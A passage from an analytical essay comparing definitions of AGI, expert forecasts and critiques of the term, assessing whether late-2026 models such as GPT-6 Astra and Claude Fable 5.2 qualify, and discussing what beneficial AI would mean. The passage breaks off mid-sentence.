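He extends the scale to groups, and usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year. That is 40,000 times the work of 20,000 experts over ten years, the example used earlier for DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

Ngo chose time because staying coherent over a long task is hard for AI, and because training on long tasks takes more computing power and yields less data. But the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. A computer can instantly multiply two 100-digit numbers, which takes a person hours by hand. A system with uneven abilities could beat experts at most one-day tasks and still fail at some that take people a minute.

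METR uses a similar idea to measure AI progress in software. Its "time horizon" is how long a coding task can be, measured by the time it takes people, for an AI to complete it with a given reliability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Even a one-year time horizon would cover only software, while a one-year AGI must beat experts at most cognitive tasks.

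The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects "human-level" because people's abilities differ too much for there to be a single human level. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reinterprets A, G and I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves "AGI" for systems that are high in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but mostly waits for instructions. Aguirre thinks this combination would let AI replace people completely and make it very hard to control. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack this combination.

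Autonomy requires reliability as well as independence. As Aguirre points out, a system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time (0.97²⁰ is 0.54). Such a system can be very useful with a supervisor who catches its mistakes, but it could not safely do the job alone.

Aguirre's "full" AGI must also perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. This standard is close to the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI and far above the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues.

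Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks and can run as millions of copies. He compares it to a country of geniuses, a phrase Aguirre cites to illustrate superintelligence. But according to Scienceline, his 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns of AI that equals people in many fields, which is closer to AGI. The two descriptions differ partly because the first can include many copies, and a million geniuses working together would meet some definitions of superintelligence.

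### Every task and every job

Surveys of AI researchers offer the clearest evidence that the choice of term changes forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as when a court needs a jury member, and to forecast when automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

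Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reached 50 per cent, for the 2023 survey and two earlier ones.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

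If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents forecast it about 70 years later. Both forecasts can be right only if the respondents understood the questions differently than the researchers intended.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labour came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Some may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. *The case for AGI by 2030*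 suggests that respondents either weren't thinking very carefully or expected people to prefer human priests and artists, although the instructions were to ignore such preferences. Thinking about particular jobs probably makes the obstacles easier to imagine, but this is my guess and would be hard to prove from these data.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts, even with the same definition of HLMI. Respondents put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away when the question gave probabilities and asked for years, compared with 34 years away when it gave years and asked for probabilities.

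The meaning of HLMI has also changed. In an earlier survey that Karnofsky cites, it meant a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly uses this older definition when reporting the gap in the 2023 survey. The mistake makes the gap look less puzzling, because machines could take over most professions long before they could do the last one.

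Wording can matter even more for small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave percentages, but about 750,000 times lower when they gave “1 in X” odds and saw examples of other unlikely events.

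### Newer forecasts

The 2023 survey is now mostly of historical interest. Its respondents expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until 2025, though according to *The case for AGI by 2030* it probably already could. In July 2025, Katja Grace said in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. But the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published that October, covers only 2022 and 2023.

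The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its 2025 panel about AI's effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That effect would be very large but could still fall well short of another industrial revolution. Whether the panel expects "transformative AI" by 2040 therefore depends on which of the two meanings is used.

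The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, though he still thought 2027 the most likely year (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In December 2025 his colleague Eli Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2032. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

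In its latest forecasts, from 10 November 2026, the group expects much shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. From this, the forecasters estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

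A surprise that large is a good reason to expect automation sooner, but also a reason to distrust the model, and the group says it hasn't reached strong conclusions about what went wrong. Simpler methods give dates between 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on the same report or on staff estimates of how much AI helps them. Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whose dates to trust either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

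These dates don't directly contradict the older survey's 2047, because HLMI includes every physical task, such as surgery or wiring a house, which a Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't need to do. Someone could consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and HLMI twenty years later, although most people who expect the former so soon also think it would greatly speed up the arrival of HLMI.

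### A narrow success and an expensive genius

Two imaginary systems show how much these definitions differ. The first does all the research needed to develop cheap fusion power but can do nothing else. The fusion power then changes the economy as much as steam engines did. The second system is as good as top experts at all desk work and needs no supervision, but costs $10,000 an hour to run.

| Term | Fusion system | Expensive general system |
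|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Yes | Only if a little of its work is enough to transform society |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | No | No, because people are cheaper |
| PASTA | No | Doubtful, since few copies could run |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Probably not, if the same money buys more research from people |
| t-AGI | No | Yes |
| Aguirre's full AGI | No | Yes |

The fusion system supports Karnofsky's decision to leave out generality. A funder that watched only for AGI would miss it, along with a surveillance system that helped a dictator stay in power forever. But the term "transformative AI" covers such different systems that it is little help in choosing precautions. The fusion system might need ordinary safety rules for power stations, while a system that could outwit its operators would need very different precautions.

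The expensive system is harder to judge. If the cost of running it fell fourfold each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI workload, an hour would cost about $39 after four years. People using a definition that ignores cost would have had four years' warning. Ngo leaves cost out for a different reason. He expects that an AI that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. A few hours of expensive work could also matter a great deal if somebody used them to design a weapon. For most jobs, though, workers would notice nothing until the price fell, so a forecast of unemployment needs a definition that includes cost.

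### Whose interests the term serves

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term's vagueness is useful to the people who promote it. Companies can raise billions to build something that nobody can define, so nobody can show that they have failed. The promise of AGI also makes existing problems look less urgent. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested that we need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender add that such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

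The strongest part of this argument doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible. Even if AGI is possible, a politician who delays cutting emissions because of it is relying on a machine that doesn't exist, has no agreed definition and might not solve the problem. Hanna and Bender also say that many people focused on AGI want to abandon all other socially beneficial work. That exaggerates the position of effective altruists, since Karnofsky argued for AI as one priority among several.

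A company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, though, and several of the people who take AGI most seriously want to stop it from being built. Aguirre uses the concept to argue for limits on computing power and strict liability for developers, neither of which would help a company raise money. The more precise definitions are also less open to this criticism, because a company that promised a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2027 and still needed its human researchers would clearly have failed to deliver. Aguilera Briones notes that research on the behavior and risks of AI systems can go ahead without the label "AGI".

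In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which Hanna and Bender recommend, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements can be traced back to twentieth-century eugenics, and that the pursuit of AGI has inherited some eugenic ideals, such as ranking people by intelligence and trying to create superior beings. TESCREAL is their acronym for the movements, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future).

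This history can explain why some people find the goal attractive, and it is a good reason to check whose welfare they leave out, but it can't show that AGI is impossible or that its risks are imaginary. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were also eugenicists, and scientists who reject their views on heredity still use their work on correlation.

Their second argument is that a system meant to do anything has no specification, so nobody can say what a complete test of it would include. Engineers can test a bridge because someone has specified the loads it must bear. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

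A possible reply is that developers could test a general system for each use they sell, just as we license people, who are also general, for particular roles. A medical examiner tests whether a doctor can practise medicine, not whether she can do everything. Testing each use works reasonably well for a tool that does only what its users ask, but less well for an autonomous agent, which may do things that nobody thought to test and can act on a much larger scale than one doctor. Aguirre largely agrees with the critics here. He says that both a general system's answers and the range of things it does can be unpredictable, and he too recommends more limited tools.

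In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement between people who want different things, and that it lets researchers postpone deciding what a system is for and who should benefit, since a general system is supposedly for everything. They recommend that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals, and that more people have a say in choosing them.

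Defenders of AGI as a goal can point out that general methods have often worked better than specialised ones. Language models learned to translate, summarise and write code from the same training, and separate projects for each might have taken longer. This is a reason to use general methods, but it doesn't show which problems a laboratory should solve with them. A laboratory that wants to cure malaria can use a general model without making generality its aim.

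Forecasters and safety researchers have a simpler reply, because they can use a concept without wanting the thing it describes. Epidemiologists need a definition of a pandemic, but that doesn't mean they want one. The objection is much stronger against the companies that have made AGI their mission.

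## Whether the systems of 2026 are AGI

The most careful argument that AGI already exists appeared seven months before Astra. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson in the university's account, they think a generally intelligent system needs breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). It doesn't have to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass people.

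Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. A system at the first tier can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. A system at the second performs at gold-medal level in academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and his colleagues judge that the best models have already reached the second tier, and they argue that anyone who considers individual humans generally intelligent should therefore say the same of these models.

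Much of their case is that people would also fail the standards critics set for machines. They answer the objection that language models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Each comparison is fair by itself. But Hawking could remember what he had learned the day before, and a machine with several of these limitations at once is less like any actual person than the separate comparisons suggest.

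*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that the comment treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. A machine can have general intelligence to some degree, whereas many people use "AGI" to mean a milestone with consequences for jobs and safety. Chen and his colleagues say that autonomy and profitability are not part of intelligence. OpenAI's Charter requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at paid work, so Chen and his colleagues could be right about intelligence even if no system met the Charter's definition.

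OpenAI's own claim in September was vaguer. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and linked this to the Charter. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he said of Astra itself that "it might be about this model" and left users to decide. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but he now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

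Huang made his announcement a few days later, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips made by his company, so he is hardly a neutral judge. Brockman's claim covers three models, and listeners can choose the definition of AGI, so it is very hard to refute but provides little information about Astra.

### Two scores for the same games

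Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how quickly the systems improved in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

In the Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long sessions so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings that control how much the model reasons. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

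| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it greatly in the Standard set-up, although a little reasoning scored lower there than none.

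In July, OpenAI had already argued for letting models keep their reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official software. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense the session.

OpenAI seems to be right if the comparison is with people. A human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago, and would probably play worse if she forgot everything except her notes. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard set-up. That set-up also gives every company's model the same conditions, so 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 for Sol and 30.2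 for Claude Opus 5, but the footnote about changed settings mentions only Astra.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. Under Chollet's definition, a system that needs more experience is less intelligent, so this result is better evidence for his kind of AGI than a high score on an ordinary exam.

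The 99.9 per cent run cost about $170 per game, even if it covered all 110 private games. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the games measure adaptability rather than all of human intelligence. He thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

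### From examinations to jobs

Astra's other results are uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best limit had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, it scored only 41.4 per cent, though that was ten points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and more than twice Sol's score.

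A competent office worker might not get full marks either, so a score of 41.4 per cent doesn't mean that Astra is 41.4 per cent as good as one. Comparing models with each other is safer, and no model led on every test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra behind Fable 5.1 on a combined measure of software engineering, although OpenAI's own table puts Astra ahead on several coding tests. Fable 5.1 also scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with 65.0 per cent to Astra's 57.2.

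Newer models have since overtaken both. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is second, five points above the September version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The September version scored 59.3 per cent, so the new score should be about 64.5 per cent.

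*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers saw the new models get stuck in unproductive loops and stop before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better. Such failures would matter more to an employer than a few points' difference on an index, because someone has to notice that the work has stopped.

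For this reason, the most useful evidence for the economic definitions comes from an employer. The research organisation Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The models had to find the relevant background information and use the right tools themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models in October, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. In November the organisation tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

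Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability to do useful work. Designers often adjust a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to compare either with people. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

Epoch AI is one small organisation with unusual work, so its results can't show how models would do at most jobs. They still count against the claim that current systems meet the Charter's definition, which requires systems to outperform people, not just do two-thirds of what an employer wants. OpenAI could have provided broader evidence with GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, but it published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026).

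### The tests researchers had already proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed before anyone knew its scores. This helps prevent people from choosing a definition to suit the result. But nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities involved.

The Society relied on earlier GPT models for Turing's game. In a March 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. The Society also used earlier models for the Lovelace Test, in which a system must produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. A newer model can usually do what its predecessors could, so the inference from earlier models is reasonable, if not certain.

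Inferring in the other direction is riskier. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI announced the proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, which made it easy to credit Astra with the discovery. As the Society notes, abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. A company with a brilliant mathematical model, a good office assistant and a capable robot doesn't yet have a single system that can do all three jobs.

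Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a test that addresses this problem. They chose ten substantially different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited these criteria in his response to Huang. Because the threshold is eight, a system can have two serious weaknesses and still pass, but it can't pass by being superb at mathematics alone. And since Marcus and Brundage fixed the number in advance, neither a company nor its critics can change it after seeing the results. The list is short, though, and passing would not prove that a system could do most of what people do.

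Even the Navier–Stokes proof, which may belong in the third of Chen's tiers, shows ability in only one field. Breadth is the harder part of AGI to establish, and a mathematical breakthrough is no evidence that the same system could run a small office. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov also showed ability in only one field, although today's models can at least attempt office work, which Deep Blue could not.

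### What the sceptics think is missing

Such gaps don't worry Agüera y Arcas. He and Norvig called the models of 2023 general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He tells Musser that people can make an open-ended range of requests to a language model, and that today's models can call on other programs where they are weak. This is a good defence of their generality but little evidence of how well they do each task, so someone who accepts it can still think the models fall short of the Charter's standard, or even the median worker's.

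Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to absorb the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would learn better from much less reading. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are only a partial answer to him. They show that Astra needs little experience of a new game, but not how much it had to read beforehand to become so quick. Chollet's definition would count whatever part of that reading helps with the games.

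Goertzel's objection that Astra lacked a creative spark is hard to test. OpenAI reports that in a formula about unusually large gaps between primes, Astra improved one term that nobody had improved for more than 80 years. Few people would call a mathematician unoriginal for doing that. Goertzel could reply that improving a known result takes a different kind of creativity from thinking of a new question, but he would then need to say what a system must create to change his mind.

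The dispute over memory is easier to test. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in its own network or in written notes, provided it learns from its users and adapts to them. He said notes have worked surprisingly well. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental way to keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work. That might be enough to recall yesterday's grocery list, one of the memory tasks on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues would want to know whether the notes hide a missing ability. One test would be to correct a system's mistake and, days later, give it a different problem that invites the same mistake. The system would have to apply what it learned from the correction, because a note of the first answer would not help.

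Models also seem to do better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at open-ended ones. One would expect this gap from the way developers train them, because a computer can mark millions of attempted proofs, but marking millions of research plans would be expensive.

A model that scores 97.6 per cent in mathematics and 65 per cent on an employer's tasks fits this pattern, but a single comparison can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he took from his own job. The later 65 per cent doesn't necessarily show rapid progress on open-ended work, because Ho counted whole tasks, while the later figure is the average share of criteria that models met. A model could meet two-thirds of the criteria on every task without finishing any of them properly.

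Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical uses of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That describes the system well, but people who want a yes-or-no answer will still disagree about how uneven a system can be and count as AGI. Genewein and colleagues list many of this year's mathematical results but still describe human-level AGI as a goal developers have not reached.

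### Verdicts by definition

The table applies the main definitions to the best public models of late 2026, chiefly GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It also relies on the September version of Astra where the makers or testers of these models have published too little. Competent AGI is probably the closest of the undecided cases. Epoch AI's staff may well be better than the median skilled adult, so a model could miss their standard and still qualify as Competent AGI.

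| Definition | Verdict | Deciding or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues, level 1), and Agüera y Arcas's view | Yes | Models attempt almost any mental task and often do better than an unskilled person |
| General intelligence as Chen and his colleagues define it | Yes | Expert results in several fields, though weak practical work at Epoch AI counts against the second tier |
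| Competent AGI (level 2) | Undecided | Missing: an agreed list of tasks, with scores for skilled adults on each |
| OpenAI's Charter | Undecided, but the evidence leans towards no | Missing: a comparison with paid workers across many occupations, and a decision about physical work |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undecided | Missing: published scores for any model since GPT-5, especially for long-term memory |
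| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it (ARC Prize) | Undecided | Missing: similar efficiency outside small games with fixed rules |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Undecided | Missing: a computable score and a threshold for AGI |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided | Missing: results for one system on all ten tasks |
| Transformative AI | No | No change as large as the industrial revolution has happened yet |
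| HLMI | No | People still do many physical tasks better or more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Lifland and colleagues expect it in 2027 |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | No | Models miss an ordinary employer's standard, and this definition requires top experts' level at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | No | Models are far above people in some fields but not in virtually all |

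## What it would mean for AGI to benefit humanity

None of these verdicts depends on whether a system benefits people. A superintelligence that passed the hardest test in the table could still kill everyone, and a medical program that failed every test could save thousands of lives. A company that promises AGI that benefits humanity is therefore promising both to build AGI and to make it beneficial, and the second promise is vaguer.

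### Four aims in one word

People who call an AI system beneficial may have any of these aims in mind:

1. It does no catastrophic harm.
2. It does what its operator intends.
3. It acts on good values.
4. Its gains reach everyone.

A system can meet each aim without meeting the next. An assistant that keeps booking the wrong train doesn't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't do what its operator intends. A writing program that helps a fraudster cheat pensioners does what its operator intends, but it doesn't act on good values. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill compares a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which works equally well on a nail and on somebody's skull. A medical system might be honest, gentle and unwilling to help anyone do harm, but most of the world would get nothing from it if it cost $100,000 a year.

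Achieving one item on this list doesn't guarantee the others, though. A free model that obeyed everyone would spread its gains widely, but it would also obey a terrorist who wanted to make a virus. "Alignment" covers only obedience and good values, so a developer could solve it completely and still leave most people no better off.

Even obedience becomes harder to define as AI systems improve. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it followed instructions. We know what success looks like when a program books a flight, but someone who tells a superintelligence to end poverty is choosing among plans she could not read in a lifetime, and she may have no intentions about most of what they contain.

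Sharing the gains from AGI depends on much more than the AI system itself. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promises to resist the concentration of power and says it wants everyone to be able to have an excellent life. Its proposals include public wealth funds, tax reform and safety nets that adapt to job losses. Only governments can do most of these things, so OpenAI could keep every promise about its models without the gains being shared.

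### Friendly AI and extrapolated wishes

Some of the earliest proposals relied on the machine itself having good values. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that can plan in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. The term refers to behaviour, not feelings. One of his summaries of the goal included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He put good values above obedience, writing that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

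He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller could find out which side is safer and direct cars to it. This works because the parties disagree only about a fact. If one party cared more about safety and the other about freedom, they could still disagree about the speed limit even if they agreed on every accident statistic.

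Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to choose the values. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to work out the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed.

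Agreement here depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, not just on how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also made it easier to stop something than to start it. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't now understand, the AI should not push us to eat more of it, but it probably should stop us from destroying all we have. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

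Nobody knows how to do this calculation, and well-informed people might never agree about religion or about how to weigh liberty against equality. In such cases the AI would leave the matter alone. This is cautious, but it means the method settles less than one might hope. The method also raises a problem of consent. A patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions might accept one if she lost her faith, but that doesn't entitle a doctor to give her one today. Yudkowsky accepts something like this between people. He says a friend should respect Fred's choice if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine powerful enough to grant dangerous wishes. He may be right, but a machine that can overrule everyone seems to need more consent than a friend does.

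### Principles for developers

In his 2014 book, Bostrom proposes a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggests that a company could follow the principle and still reward its investors by promising to share only its profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. If a company with that promise made $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $2 trillion, or about $250 for each of eight billion people, which is nearly three months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

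The Asilomar principles, which came out of a Future of Life Institute conference in California in January 2017, include almost the same sentence and add "rather than one state or organization". The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. They call separately for safety, for goals that match human values, for human control over which decisions to delegate, and for shared prosperity, so they cover all four aims. Their breadth is also a weakness, since nearly everyone can support "widely shared ethical ideals" when the phrase gives no guidance on what to do if ideals conflict.

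In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, with no ideals written down in advance. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty would give them a reason to ask before acting. But billions of people have conflicting preferences, and a machine that learned them all perfectly would still need a way to decide whose to satisfy.

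The philosopher Iason Gabriel took up that problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguishes several things a system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. For example, a smoker may tell a machine to order cigarettes even though quitting is in her interest. Gabriel argues that, because people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and install it. He considers human rights that different cultures already agree on, principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and voting methods for combining people's views.

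Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would restrict the AI itself instead. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that solve particular problems, have limited autonomy and keep humanity "at the top of the food chain". His main example is Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, which solved 85 per cent of a journal's very hard cases, while the doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. Such a system is easier to contain, but it is superhuman narrow AI, not superintelligence in the usual sense. His first example of what the technology is for, though, is an AI companion that he promises will help everyone learn, plan and get things done. That sounds like a general system, so the safety that comes from specialisation doesn't obviously extend to it. Suleyman acknowledges that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that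 a superintelligence is safe.

Another approach makes control by society part of what "beneficial" means. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), the Chinese researcher Fan Yaolin argues that society needs AGI it can govern. One mistaken command to an agent with access to other systems can cause a chain of damage, and checking each output separately may not reveal where the chain began. Fan therefore wants developers to design AGI so that people can observe what it does, trace who or what was responsible and constrain it. This is a sensible condition for any of the four aims, but it isn't enough for the last two, because a government could trace and constrain a system and still use it to oppress people.

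Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes the goal as five "pillars". In a good future:

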